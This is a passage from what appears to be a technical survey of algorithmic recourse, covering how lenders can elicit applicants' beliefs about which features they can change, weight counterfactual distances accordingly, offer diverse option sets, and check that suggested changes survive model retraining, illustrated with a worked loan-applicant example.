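Participants also revised their answers. Of those who set a difficulty level, 28% immediately changed it, mostly from "easy" to "very easy" or from "hard" to "very hard". Either step changes the multiplier by a factor of five. Of those who set a range, 88% immediately changed it. Wang and colleagues think participants were learning how the controls worked. If so, a form that accepts only the first answer would often record something the person didn't mean.

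Trying out values seems to have helped people decide which preferences to set. Although the task didn't require it, 32 of the 41 participants changed feature values to see what the model would predict. They then set preferences for about half the features they had tried changing, compared with 14% of the others.

### Turning comparisons into costs

Most people could say whether their address or their income is easier to change, but few could say how many times easier. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, therefore ask only for comparisons and calculate the numbers from them.

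They need numbers because a ranking isn't enough to tell which of two plans is easier. In their example, the loan amount is the easiest feature to change, followed by address, income and age. One plan changes the amount and the age, and the other changes the address and the income. With this same ranking, the second plan is easier if address and income are nearly as easy to change as the amount, but the first is easier if they are nearly as hard to change as age.

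The Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating competitors from the results of their matches, gives each feature f a strength β. The probability that a person will call f easier to change than g is:

p(f easier than g) = exp(β_f) / (exp(β_f) + exp(β_g))

The cost of changing a feature is then −β. Suppose the invented applicant answers the same questions on several occasions. She calls savings easier than income three times out of four, and card debt easier than savings two times out of three. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, which fixes the strengths once income is set to zero:

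| Feature | exp(β) | β | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | 3 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Card debt | 6 | 1.79 | −1.79 |

The model also predicts an answer to the question nobody asked. She should call card debt easier than income six times out of seven.

Setting income's β to zero was arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The costs must therefore be converted into positive weights before they are used in a distance function, where a negative cost would reward her for moving a feature as far as possible.

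A deeper problem is that the model estimates the gap in difficulty between two changes from how inconsistently she compares them. If she called card debt easier to change than savings every time, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and only an assumption about which strengths are likely would keep it finite. If all her answers were perfectly consistent, they would provide only a ranking. Pooling many people's answers avoids this, but the gap then reflects how much they agree with one another. If everyone agreed that one change was slightly easier than another, the model would estimate a huge difference.

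Rawal and Lakkaraju tested the method on simulated answers for sets of 5 to 20 features and found that it could recover the strengths. They drew the strengths from between 0 and 1, so even the easiest feature lost at least 27% of its comparisons with the hardest. Real people may answer more consistently, which would make the strengths harder to estimate. Comparing every pair once takes 6 questions for 4 features and 190 for 20.

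Some of those questions are also absurd, such as whether it is easier to change one's race or one's national origin. Rawal and Lakkaraju suggest asking people to compare whole plans instead. If a person prefers one plan, the method counts this as weak evidence that each feature in that plan is easier to change than each feature in the other. This worked in simulations with 20 features and plans that changed up to six of them, but Rawal and Lakkaraju have no proof that it works in general.

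### Choosing among plans

De Toni and colleagues' system, PEAR, also relies on comparisons, but it picks each question in the light of the answers so far. It begins with a prior, a spread of guesses about how costly each change is for people in general. It then shows the applicant between two and four plans that would all lead to approval, asks which she prefers, and updates its guesses. It assumes that she usually picks the cheapest plan but sometimes doesn't:

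p(picks plan I) = exp(−λC(I)) / Σ_J exp(−λC(J))

C(I) is the cost of plan I to her, the sum runs over all the plans on offer, and a larger λ means she picks a costlier plan less often. Suppose half of applicants are savers and half are earners. For savers, putting away £6,000 has a cost of 1 and getting a £12,000 raise has a cost of 2. For earners, the costs are reversed. With λ = 1, a saver picks the savings plan 73% of the time and an earner 27%. If the applicant picks the savings plan once, the probability that she is a saver rises from 50% to 73%. If she picks it again, the probability rises to 88%.

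PEAR does the same with a continuous range of difficulty for each change. It chooses sets of plans that are likely to include a good one however difficult she finds each change, and her choice from such a set also helps reveal those difficulties. After each answer, its next question assumes she has taken the first step of the plan she chose. This lets it learn that one step can make another easier, as when a new qualification makes it easier to get a raise.

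De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on simulated users with census and credit data. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the plan is as good as the one PEAR would find if it knew how hard each change was for the user, and 1 means it is only as good as the plan PEAR would give the average person. After ten questions, when users chose from four plans and never made mistakes, regret was 0.09 on the census data and 0.15 on the credit data. When users chose from two plans and sometimes made mistakes, regret was 0.40 on the census data and 0.45 on the credit data.

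De Toni and colleagues describe the plans as costing at least 50% less than ones that ignore preferences, but regret measures only the avoidable part of the cost. If the ideal plan costs 100 and the average person's plan costs 150, a regret of 0.45 means a plan costing 122.5, a saving of 18%. The noisy users also chose according to the same formula that PEAR uses to interpret their choices, which real people may not do. And if the prior fits a minority group poorly, PEAR will need more questions to learn what its members find hard.

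Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) tested a related method with 12 people, mostly students, in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*. Each participant used two interfaces, playing a different fictional applicant each time. The first proposed a single plan, had participants say how achievable each change was, and used their answers to find a better plan. The second resembled GAM Coach, with several plans and free access to all the features. No difference in the ratings was statistically significant. Some participants commented that the first interface was quicker, and others that they enjoyed having more control in the second, although none of them made elaborate use of that control.

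A lender could also learn from what people do with its advice. Beretta imagines a system that rates education as easy to change and so keeps recommending it. If users ignore that advice and change jobs instead, the system's ratings of how hard the two changes are relative to each other are wrong, and it could revise them. The lender doesn't have to ask users anything, but the first users get the bad advice.

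### When the recipient is wrong

The participants in both interface studies were role-playing, and the rest of the evidence is simulated, so nobody reported on their own finances. None of the studies checked whether people could make the changes they called easy.

Whether the lender should correct an applicant's belief or accept it largely depends on who is in a better position to know. If she believes that moving her card debt to another card will reduce it, or that years with her last employer count, she is wrong about how the lender's features work, and the lender should correct her. If she says that medical bills prevent her from saving, the lender has no better information and should take her word for it. Both may know something about how much effort a change would take. The lender may be able to tell her how long other customers took to pay off £3,000, but she should have the last word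 on her own case. A preference can't be false, though it may rest on a false belief. Somebody who refuses to consider a smaller loan because she thinks the lender would hold it against her might reconsider if she learned that it wouldn't.

A recipient who wrongly says that she can change something eventually finds out, because the plan she gets fails. If she wrongly says that she can't, the search never shows her the option, so she has no reason to question her answer. In the running example, because of her mistake about the pay scale, the search leaves out the £42,000 counterfactual and returns one that is slightly farther away, at 1.75 MADs instead of 1.5.

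The loss can be much larger. Budde and colleagues measured the effect of people ruling out features, using loan data generated from known causal equations. One of their methods searches a grid of possible actions and accepts only results at least as plausible as the applicant's present situation. The table shows the percentage of applicants for whom this method found advice that worked.

| Features the applicant can act on | Successful advice |
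|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 1 | 22.0% |

A faster method that favors plausible results but doesn't require them still found advice for 83.6% of people who could act on only one feature. But only about a quarter of the results were as plausible as the person's starting point.

These figures are accurate for people who really can't act on the other features, but for people who are mistaken, they show what is lost by taking "impossible" at face value. A lender could catch some of these mistakes by running the search a second time without the applicant's own restrictions. If the second result requires a much smaller change, the lender can show her both results and ask whether she is sure about the feature she ruled out. She should be free to say yes without giving a reason, since the reason may be an illness she doesn't want her bank to know about.

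## How to build beliefs about changeability into the distance

Once the lender knows what the applicant believes she can change, the simplest way to use those beliefs is to multiply each feature's part of the distance by a changeability weight, cₖ, as GAM Coach does:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ cₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose the applicant in the example thinks that one MAD of extra income (£8,000) would be twice as hard to get as one MAD of extra savings (£3,000), and that those savings would be twice as hard as paying off one MAD of card debt (£1,000). She can't speed up the growth of her years in the job, so that feature gets an infinite weight, which rules out changing it.

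| Change | Size in MADs | Weight | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +£12,000 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Savings +£6,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Card debt −£3,000 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Job +6 years | 1.2 | ∞ | ∞ |

The closest counterfactual is now to cut her card debt by £3,000, which was the largest of the four changes before weighting.

Only the ratios between the weights matter here, so 40, 20 and 10 would give the same answer. The ratios don't have to be exact either. The answer stays the same until the weight on savings falls from 2 to 1.5, or the weight on income from 4 to 2. Below those points, it switches from paying off debt to saving £6,000 or earning £12,000 more, respectively. In GAM Coach, moving a feature from "hard" to "very hard" multiplies its weight by five, which is easily enough to cause such a switch.

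### What a weight means

"Four times as hard" is a vague thing to ask someone to believe. It becomes more precise if the applicant's belief takes the form of a probability distribution over where each feature could be when she next applies. Suppose her belief about feature k is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at the present value and falls away exponentially on both sides:

p(x′ₖ) = (1 / 2bₖ) exp(−|x′ₖ − xₖ| / bₖ)

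The scale bₖ is large if she thinks the feature could move a long way. The negative logarithm of this density is |x′ₖ − xₖ| / bₖ + ln(2bₖ). If she believes the features move independently, the densities multiply, so their negative logarithms add. The ln(2bₖ) terms are the same for every counterfactual, so they don't affect the ranking. With bₖ = MADₖ / cₖ, the remaining terms sum to the weighted distance. The closest counterfactual is therefore the approved point with the highest density under her beliefs.

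*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves a general version of this. For any distance d, the usual search finds the most probable counterfactual under a prior proportional to exp(−d). This prior is Laplace for absolute distance and normal for squared distance. The paper stresses that the user specifies the prior, which needn't match how the data arose.

The weights can be turned into statements that the applicant could agree or disagree with. Under a Laplace belief, the chance that a feature moves at least as far as a given change is exp(−d), where d is the weighted distance of that change. Her weights imply a 0.2% chance that her income will move by £12,000 or more, a 1.8% chance that her savings will move by £6,000 or more, and a 5% chance that her card debt will move by £3,000 or more. Half of each chance comes from moves in the wrong direction. The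 unweighted distance implies a 30% chance that her years in the job will move by six or more, which is implausible because she plans to apply again next year.

This suggests another way to get the weights. The lender could ask her what size of change she has an even chance of making, and set cₖ to 0.69 × MADₖ divided by her answer. If her answers were £700 for card debt and £1,400 for income, the weights would be about 1 and 4, respectively. The forms and interfaces in the last section used questions about difficulty instead, so there is no evidence on whether people would find this question easier.

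The Laplace distribution also rests on assumptions she may not share. Under it, a further £6,000 raise is no less likely after she has already had one, rises and falls are equally likely, and income is independent of years in the job, even though a new employer would change both. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change which counterfactual is closest, but it makes every change look far less likely. A lender that knows only how hard the changes are relative to one another can therefore find the closest counterfactual, but it can't tell her how likely she is to achieve it.

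### Doubt about whether a feature can change at all

Weights suit changes that get harder the further they go. They are less suitable for the applicant's doubts about her pay scale, which either has another grade or doesn't. Here is a rule made up for the example, like the lender itself. The unweighted distance stays, and each feature that changes adds a fixed charge:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ + β Σ (−ln pₖ)

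The second sum covers only the features that change, and pₖ is the applicant's estimate of the probability that she can change feature k at all. The penalty is zero for a feature she is certain she can change and grows without limit as pₖ approaches zero. β sets how much extra distance she would accept to avoid a feature she doubts she can change.

Suppose she puts the probabilities at 0.2 for income, 0.5 for savings, 0.9 for card debt and 0.01 for years in the job.

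| β | Income | Savings | Card debt | Years in job | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.20 | Years in job |
| 0.3 | 1.98 | 2.21 | 3.03 | 2.58 | Income |
| 1 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 3.11 | 5.81 | Savings |
| 2 | 4.72 | 3.39 | 3.21 | 10.41 | Card debt |

The answer moves from years in the job to income at a β of about 0.10, then to savings at about 0.55 and to card debt at about 1.70. Her beliefs stay the same throughout. Only the weight she gives to a shorter route against a more certain one changes, and her probabilities don't determine that weight.

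For a plan that changes two features, the penalties add up to −β ln(p₁p₂), where p₁p₂ is the probability that both changes are possible if her doubts about them are unrelated. The rule therefore favours plans that change few features, as Karimi and colleagues' count of changed features does, but it penalises a change more the more she doubts that it is possible.

The charge doesn't grow with the size of the change, so it matters less when a larger change is needed. If β = 2 and the applicant needed 1.2 points instead of 0.6, saving £12,000 would have a distance of 5.4. Paying off £6,000 of card debt, if she owed that much, would have a distance of 6.2. Savings would therefore replace card debt as the smallest change, whereas under the weights 4, 2 and 1, doubling the shortfall doesn't affect the ranking.

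### Penalising unfamiliar features

Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, start from what people know about instead of what they can change. They imagine a patient at risk of diabetes who is told to cut his blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and eat 50 g more carbohydrate. He thinks in terms of weight and exercise, so a more useful explanation would be to run for 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg. Their method, KICE (Knowledge Integration in Counterfactual Explanation), minimises:

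cost = Σₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)² + λ Σ_{k∉E} (xₖ − x′ₖ)²

E is the set of features the user knows about. The first sum covers every feature and the second covers only those outside E, so KICE gives features in E a weight of 1 and all others 1 + λ. The same formula works if E instead contains the features the user believes she can change.

Suppose the applicant names savings and card debt. With the features scaled by their MADs, the closest counterfactuals are:

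| λ | Income | Savings | Card debt | Years in job | Squared distance, without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +£3,560 | +£1,000 | −£220 | +2.78 | 0.67 |
| 9 | +£1,120 | +£3,160 | −£700 | +0.88 | 1.65 |
| Infinite | No change | +£4,150 | −£920 | No change | 2.77 |

With λ = 9, most of the change is in the features she named, but she still needs a small raise and ten and a half more months in her job. Very small changes add almost nothing to the distance once they are squared, so in this example no finite λ eliminates them. Even with λ = 999, she would need four more days in the job. If she can't change a feature, the search has to hold that feature fixed.

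To find the closest point, KICE adapts the random sampling of Growing Spheres. Points at equal distance, as KICE measures it, form an ellipsoid instead of a sphere, so each layer it samples is √(1 + λ) times as wide along the familiar features as along the others, or about 3.2 times when λ is 9.

Jeyasothy and colleagues tested KICE on an artificial two-feature dataset called half-moons, on Boston house prices, and on breast cancer diagnoses. They had no real users, so they trained a shallow decision tree on each dataset and treated the features it used as the ones a person would know. The table compares KICE with a search that ignores this knowledge and with one that changes only the known features. In each cell, the first number is the squared distance over all features, and the second is the part that comes from unfamiliar features.

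| Dataset | Ignoring knowledge | KICE | Known features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (λ = 4) | 0.32, 0.14 | 0.42, 0.08 | 1.48, 0 |
| Boston housing (λ = 1) | 1.48, 0.70 | 1.72, 0.13 | 2.26, 0 |
| Breast cancer (λ = 6) | 8.82, 7.27 | 10.74, 1.25 | 22.42, 0 |

On the breast cancer data, KICE increased the squared distance by 22% and cut the part from unfamiliar features by 83%. Changing only known features made the squared distance two and a half times as large. That method found no counterfactual for 11% of the breast cancer cases and 20% of the half-moons cases, and the averages exclude those cases. KICE had the lowest total cost on all three datasets, but that is the quantity it minimises. The researchers picked each λ "to observe interesting results", so the table shows that a good compromise can exist, but not how to find one for a particular person.

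They also point out that someone might prefer an explanation that uses unfamiliar features because it can teach her something, even though familiar features may give her more confidence in the explanation. The penalty would then apply to the features inside E. With λ = 9, the applicant's explanation would be mostly about a £4,540 raise and 3.5 more years in her job. That is useless as a plan if she can change only her savings and debt. But if she thought the lender looked only at savings and debt, the explanation would tell her about a feature she had left out, which is what Asher and colleagues say someone with an incomplete belief needs. KICE itself always favours familiar features. *A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration* (2023), by the same researchers, extends the penalty to surrogate models, simple models that imitate a complex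 one near a single case.

### Beliefs as correlations

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, object to the kind of belief that squared distance implies. It is a normal distribution centred on the original point, and it takes no account of where real people are. They propose a joint prior, a single distribution that covers the original point x and the counterfactual x′ together:

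(x, x′) ~ N( [μ, μ], [Σ, αΣ; αΣ, Σ] )

Here μ is the average of the data and Σ is its covariance matrix. On its own, x′ looks like any other case from the data. α, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a feature's value now and its value in the counterfactual. With α = 1 the two points are identical, and with α = 0 the counterfactual is unrelated to the original case.

Taking the negative logarithm, as in the Laplace case, gives a squared Mahalanobis distance measured from (1 − α)μ + αx instead of from x. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns £40,000 and owes £5,000 on cards, and α is 0.8. For the invented applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £4,000, the distance is smallest at an income of £32,000 and a card debt of £4,200, so her present situation is already some way from the centre. The shift towards the average helps with income but is in the wrong direction for card debt,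 because it favours owing more.

To make a feature immutable, Williams and colleagues set the correlation between its present and counterfactual values to 1, which has the same effect as an infinite weight. Their framework allows other correlations too, so a lender could use 0.95 for a feature the applicant thinks will barely change and 0.5 for one she finds easy to change. Williams and colleagues themselves use a single correlation, α, for all the features that can change.

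They put their distance into four existing methods (Wachter's, DiCE, FACE and Growing Spheres) and ran each on four datasets. In all 16 comparisons, more of the counterfactual's five nearest neighbours in the data had the desired outcome. In 15 of the 16, the counterfactual was also farther from the original in Euclidean distance. With Wachter's method on census data, for example, the share of such neighbours rose from 6% to 12% and the Euclidean distance doubled.

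They then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, which of two explanations was more satisfying. The explanations came from DiCE, FACE and their own method. They expected people to prefer plausible explanations, which would put DiCE last. In 430 comparisons about German credit and 573 about census incomes, no method had a statistically significant lead. In 481 comparisons about lung cancer, the only significant result was a preference for DiCE over FACE, contrary to their expectation.

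In the credit task, participants gave more detail as their reason for preferring an explanation in 28 answers, and fewer changes in only 2. In the cancer task, where the features include anxiety, peer pressure and yellow fingers, one participant wrote "i take yellow fingers over anxiety any day". That person was weighing the features by personal preference, which a prior fitted to the data can't capture. However, these participants were judging explanations meant for somebody else, and "satisfying" could mean many things.

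### When the lender doesn't know the beliefs

A lender that has never asked the applicant anything can still send her several options and let her choose. DiCE does this by design. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, reasoned that a varied set is more likely to contain something a person can act on. As *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets it out, DiCE chooses counterfactuals c₁, …, cₙ to minimise:

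(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/n) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ diversity(c₁, …, cₙ)

The loss penalises options that miss the desired prediction y, the middle term keeps options close to the original point, and the last term rewards differences between options. For two options a distance D apart, the diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². Users can also give DiCE a weight for each feature, a range of allowed values, or a list of features that may change. *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (2022) builds on this by having each user set how far every feature may move.

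Options can differ from one another without suiting the people who receive them. Suppose half of the lender's applicants are earners and half are savers, and none of them can speed up their years in the job. Earners have weights of 1 for income, 3 for savings and 1.2 for card debt. Savers have weights of 5, 1 and 1.2. For someone in the invented applicant's position, the costs are:

| Option | Earner | Saver | Average |
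|---|---|---|---|
| Income +£12,000 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Savings +£6,000 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Card debt −£3,000 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If the lender can send only one option, paying off card debt has the lowest average cost, although it is nobody's first choice. If it can send two, it should send the raise and the savings. Earners pick the raise and savers pick the savings, so the average cost falls to 1.75. The diversity term, however, is highest for savings and card debt, a pair with an average cost of 2.8. These two options are 5 MADs apart, compared with 3.5 for income and savings, partly because each is far from her current position. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that a search can increase diversity by making large changes, which is why their formula also includes distance.

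#### Expected minimum cost

Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, turn the reasoning in this example into an objective. They imagine M users with different cost functions C₁, …, C_M and look for the set of options S that minimises the expected minimum cost:

EMC(S) = (1/M) Σᵢ min_{s∈S} Cost(x, s; Cᵢ)

The minimum is inside the sum because each imagined user needs only one good option. An option that most users would hate can still be worth including if it is the best one for one of them.

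The imagined users have to come from somewhere. To create one, Yadav and colleagues:

1. Pick a random subset of the changeable features. Changing any other feature has an infinite cost.
2. Draw preference scores for the chosen features that add up to 1. A higher score makes a feature cheaper to change.
3. Set the cost of each change by mixing two measures, the number of steps (such as from school to a bachelor's degree to a master's) and the shift in percentiles. The mix is random too.
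4. Add a little noise.

A real applicant can replace the random choices with her own list of features or her own scores. The formula's average is infinite if even one imagined user can't use any of the options, so a program must replace infinity with a large finite number.

The search, called COLS (Cost-Optimized Local Search), starts with a set of options and repeatedly alters two features in each. It swaps in a new option whenever that lowers the expected minimum cost, so the set never gets worse, but it may not end up as the best possible set. P-COLS runs several of these searches from different starting sets and keeps the best result.

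To test the method, the researchers drew new simulated users and kept their cost functions hidden from every algorithm. Each algorithm could propose ten options and query the model 5,000 times. A user counted as satisfied if the lowest-cost option had a cost below 1, the maximum for any single possible change.

| Method | Census: satisfied | Census: has a usable option | COMPAS: satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
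| DiCE | 2.5% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| FACE (better version) | 25.3% | 35.0% | 12.2% |
| Ustun and colleagues' method | 49.9% | 56.9% | 65.8% |
| P-COLS | 75.8% | 79.2% | 83.7% |

The share of census users P-COLS satisfied was 25.89 percentage points higher than the next best method's. To find out how much of this lead came from the objective, the researchers ran the same simple search with different objectives. It satisfied no users when it maximised diversity, about 10% when it minimised distance or the number of changed features, and 49.8% when it minimised expected minimum cost. Replacing the simple search with COLS raised the share to 68.8%.

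DiCE scores so low partly because of how the researchers simulated users. Its options changed 53% of the features on average, compared with 22% for P-COLS. Each simulated user rules out a random selection of features, so a plan that changes half of all features will nearly always include one the user has ruled out. The test users also came from the same distribution as the imagined ones. P-COLS still performed well when the researchers used step-based costs for one group and percentile-based costs for the other, but real people may differ from both.

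For each of 100 synthetic users, three human raters saw the user's details and preference scores and compared a plan from COLS with one from Ustun and colleagues' method. The majority preferred the COLS plan for 57% of the users and the other plan for 25%, with no preference for the remaining 18%. Raters found 60% of the COLS plans reasonable, compared with 33% of the others. Because the raters applied the scores they were given, their judgments are evidence that the plans fit those scores but don't show whether the scores resemble anyone's real preferences.

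Asking still has an advantage over guessing. Even with ten options, a fifth of the simulated census users could use none of them, and a lender may want to send fewer. Yadav and colleagues report that three options are enough for good results, and that 20 imagined users work nearly as well as 1,000.

### From a ranking to a set of weights

Budde and colleagues deal with the case in which the lender does ask, but gets only rankings or scores. The search bans the features that a person can't act on (the hard constraints) and gives the others weights (the soft constraints). If s is a feature's rank, with 1 the easiest and s_max the hardest, their formula for its weight simplifies to:

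w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × ((s − 1) / (s_max − 1))^α

The exponent α, which is unrelated to the correlation above, controls how the weights increase across features. They increase in equal steps when α = 1, while a larger α keeps them low for most features and raises them steeply for the hardest to change.

The exponent α can change which counterfactual is closest. Suppose the applicant ranks card debt as easiest to change, income next and savings hardest, and the weights run from 1 to 7. If the absolute distance is used, paying off £3,000 of debt has a weighted distance of 3 whatever α is. When α is 1, income has a weight of 4 and the £12,000 raise has a weighted distance of 6. That distance falls to 3.75 when α is 2. When α is 3, it falls to 2.63 and the raise becomes the closest counterfactual. The applicant's ranking is the same each time, and she does not choose α. Budde and colleagues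 accept that turning rankings into weights loses information, and they treat the result as a proxy for real effort.

iCARMA incorporates the weights and bans into a set of neural networks trained to give advice without solving a new problem for every applicant. One network picks which features to change, another picks the amounts, and a causal model works out the effects on other features. For a whole test population with three or four changeable features, iCARMA took about ten minutes, compared with more than two hours for an exact solver that searched a grid of 25 values per feature. The solver used the true causal equations, while iCARMA used estimates of them.

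Soft constraints use weights to make an option less attractive without removing it, so the solver found advice that worked for 95.9% of simulated loan applicants with or without rankings. With weights that rise in equal steps, the share of people whose advice included the feature they had ranked hardest fell from 61% to 44% for the solver and from 85% to 3% for iCARMA. But the share of iCARMA's results that were at least as plausible as the person's starting point also fell, from 89% to 53%. The solver's 44% is still high if some of those people ranked a feature hardest because they couldn't change it at all.

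Hard constraints remove options. As the last section described, the solver's success rate fell to 54% for people who could change two features and 22% for those who could change one. Most of this drop came from the solver's strict plausibility requirement. Without it, the solver found advice for 99.4% and 87.6% of these groups, respectively, but only a quarter of these results were as plausible as the person's starting point.

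A plausibility limit can therefore conflict with what an individual knows about herself. If the applicant is certain that she can save £6,000 and can't change anything else, it may not matter to her that few people on £30,000 have savings of £8,000. The limit is based on other people's data, and she may have a source of money that most of them lack, such as a rich relative. But if she is only guessing about what she can do, the rarity of such savings is a reason to doubt the plan.

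#### When groups differ in what they can change

In Yadav and colleagues' census test, P-COLS satisfied 76.5% of women and 76.8% of men. The team had drawn the simulated preferences without regard to gender, so the test couldn't detect unfairness that comes from one group having fewer options. Budde and colleagues built a case study to look for this kind of unfairness.

The study used simulated loan applicants and gave each one a race at random. Race had no effect on finances or on the lender's decision. Each applicant could change only two features. For applicants with a "privileged" profile, these were more likely to be income and savings, and for the rest they were more likely to be the amount and length of the loan. In one version, 90% of white applicants and 5% of non-white applicants had the privileged profile.

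Even when everyone could change all four features, women received advice that was less plausible and required larger changes than the advice men received, because gender affected other features in the simulation. The gap grew when applicants could change only two features each, even with profiles assigned at random, and it grew further when only the top quarter of earners had the privileged profile. When the profile depended on race, similar gaps also appeared between white and non-white applicants, and non-white women received the worst advice.

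The percentages are invented, so the study can't show how large such gaps are among real borrowers, but it shows how an audit could miss them. An auditor who assumed everyone could change the same four features would have found no racial difference in this population, because race affected only what people could do about a refusal.

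## How to check that the change would really alter the decision

With the weights from the last section, the applicant's closest counterfactual is to owe £1,000 on her card instead of £4,000. Suppose she gets there in eight months and applies again. The lender may be running a different model by then, or the old model may have approved people like her for no good reason. Before the explanation goes out, the lender can check for several kinds of failure:

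| Check | What it detects | What passing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the current model on the counterfactual | A search that stopped short of the boundary, as the penalty method does | Almost nothing |
| Require a score above the threshold | An approval that a slight change in the model would undo | A larger change for the applicant |
| Run retrained versions of the model | An approval that depends on one dataset or training run | Training time, and usually a larger change |
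| Run other models that are equally accurate | An approval that depends on an arbitrary choice of model | A larger change, or no affordable change at all |
| Refit the model as if many people had taken the advice | Advice that stops working once it is popular | Causal knowledge, and often a harder change |
| Look for a path to a real, correctly approved case | An approval caused by a quirk of the model | The training data and many runs of the model |
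| Repeat the search from slightly different starting points | An unstable search, or a model trained to mislead | Computing time |

### Why the closest point is fragile

The closest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, because the search could move any point beyond the boundary nearer to the original without losing the approval. Even a small shift in the boundary can therefore reverse the approval.

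Suppose the lender retrains its model on another year of data, and the constant in the formula changes from −1.6 to −1.7. With a card debt of £1,000, the applicant now scores −0.1 and the lender refuses her. If the target score in the search had been 0.1, the suggested cut in her debt would have been £3,500, and making that cut would give her a score of exactly 0 under the new model.

A change in the weight on a feature that isn't in the explanation can also cause a refusal. If the constant stays at −1.6 but the weight on income falls from 0.05 to 0.048, her £30,000 income adds 0.06 points less. That is enough for a refusal, even though the weight on her card debt is unchanged. The margin of 0.1 would cover this change too.

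Retraining could also move the boundary in her favour. If both directions are equally likely, a person exactly on the boundary has about an even chance of approval.

### Retrained models

Experimental results come uncomfortably close to that even chance. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets, covering breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit (HELOC). They generated counterfactuals for each network with eight methods, then tested them on 200 altered versions of that network. The alterations were a different random start, resampled training data, a different architecture, a few flipped labels, and small random changes to the weights.

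Counterfactuals from Wachter's search kept the desired prediction in 68% of these tests on the breast cancer data, 60% on wine, 59% on diabetes and 52% on HELOC. Yet the altered networks made nearly the same predictions as the originals on real cases. Resampling the training data, the most disruptive kind of change, altered an average of 4.9% of test predictions. The difference is probably because few real cases are near the decision boundary, whereas the search puts nearly all of its counterfactuals there.

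Several methods try to find counterfactuals that will still work if the model changes. RobX scatters random points around a candidate and runs the model on them. If the points' scores are too low or too varied, it moves the candidate towards an approved training case that passes the same test. BetaRCE trains 32 alternative models and looks for a point that is very likely to get the desired outcome from models of that kind. APΔS tests a candidate against many small random changes to the network's weights. The table gives the share of tests that the counterfactuals passed and their average distance, in MADs per feature.

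| Method | Breast cancer: survived | Breast cancer: distance | HELOC: survived | HELOC: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| Nearest real case | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 1.86 | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict threshold | 100.0% | 2.62 | 100.0% | 1.37 |

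On HELOC, counterfactuals that are almost certain to survive are about twice as far away as those from Wachter's search. The strict version of RobX increases the distance by another 43% without measurably improving survival. Distance alone doesn't ensure survival, since the nearest real case is almost as far away as RobX's moderate answer and fails much more often. APΔS finds counterfactuals that are closer than those from Wachter's search and survive more often, which means that Wachter's search was not finding the closest counterfactuals there.

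APΔS shows why a lender needs to know which model changes a method protects against. On the breast cancer data, its counterfactuals still produced the intended prediction after 94% of small changes to the network's weights, the kind of change its guarantee covers, but after only 11% of retrainings from a different random start.

A survival rate can also leave out counterfactuals that never worked. On the wine data, a method called ROAR-LIME had a survival rate of 93%, but this excluded the 27% of counterfactuals that were not valid for the original network. With those included, 68% of requests led to a counterfactual that worked before and after the change.

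The researchers altered those networks themselves. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) instead studied models updated with newer data, data from other places, or corrections to faulty records. Some updates invalidated none of the explanations, but in one case, with a support vector machine, all of them failed.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The lender may have had no strong reason to choose its model over others, because many models can make about the same number of mistakes while disagreeing about individuals. This is called predictive multiplicity. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) generated counterfactuals for one credit model and tested them on linear models and random forests whose error rates were within five percentage points of the first model's. They compared two methods that search for small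 changes, Growing Spheres and the method of Ustun and colleagues, with one that searches only among the kinds of case a neural network had learned to generate from the data.

The counterfactuals from the limited search still worked more often under almost every competing model, but they required larger shifts in percentiles. Late payments may explain the difference. People whom the credit model correctly approved had mostly paid on time, but Ustun and colleagues' method often left an applicant's late payments as they were, or changed only some of the three features that record them, because that kept the change small. A competing model that gives more weight to late payments would then refuse the applicant.

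Pawelczyk and colleagues also state that, given a perfect model of the data, a counterfactual that resembles real cases is at most twice as far away as the closest counterfactual. This can't be true in general. A model might approve an unrealistic combination of features very close to the applicant when the nearest realistic approval is far away, so the ratio between the two distances has no upper limit.

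Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, starts from a budget, the largest change a person can afford, and asks how many models she can satisfy within it. One test used 24 linear models of German credit data and a budget of 2, measured as a Euclidean distance in standard deviations:

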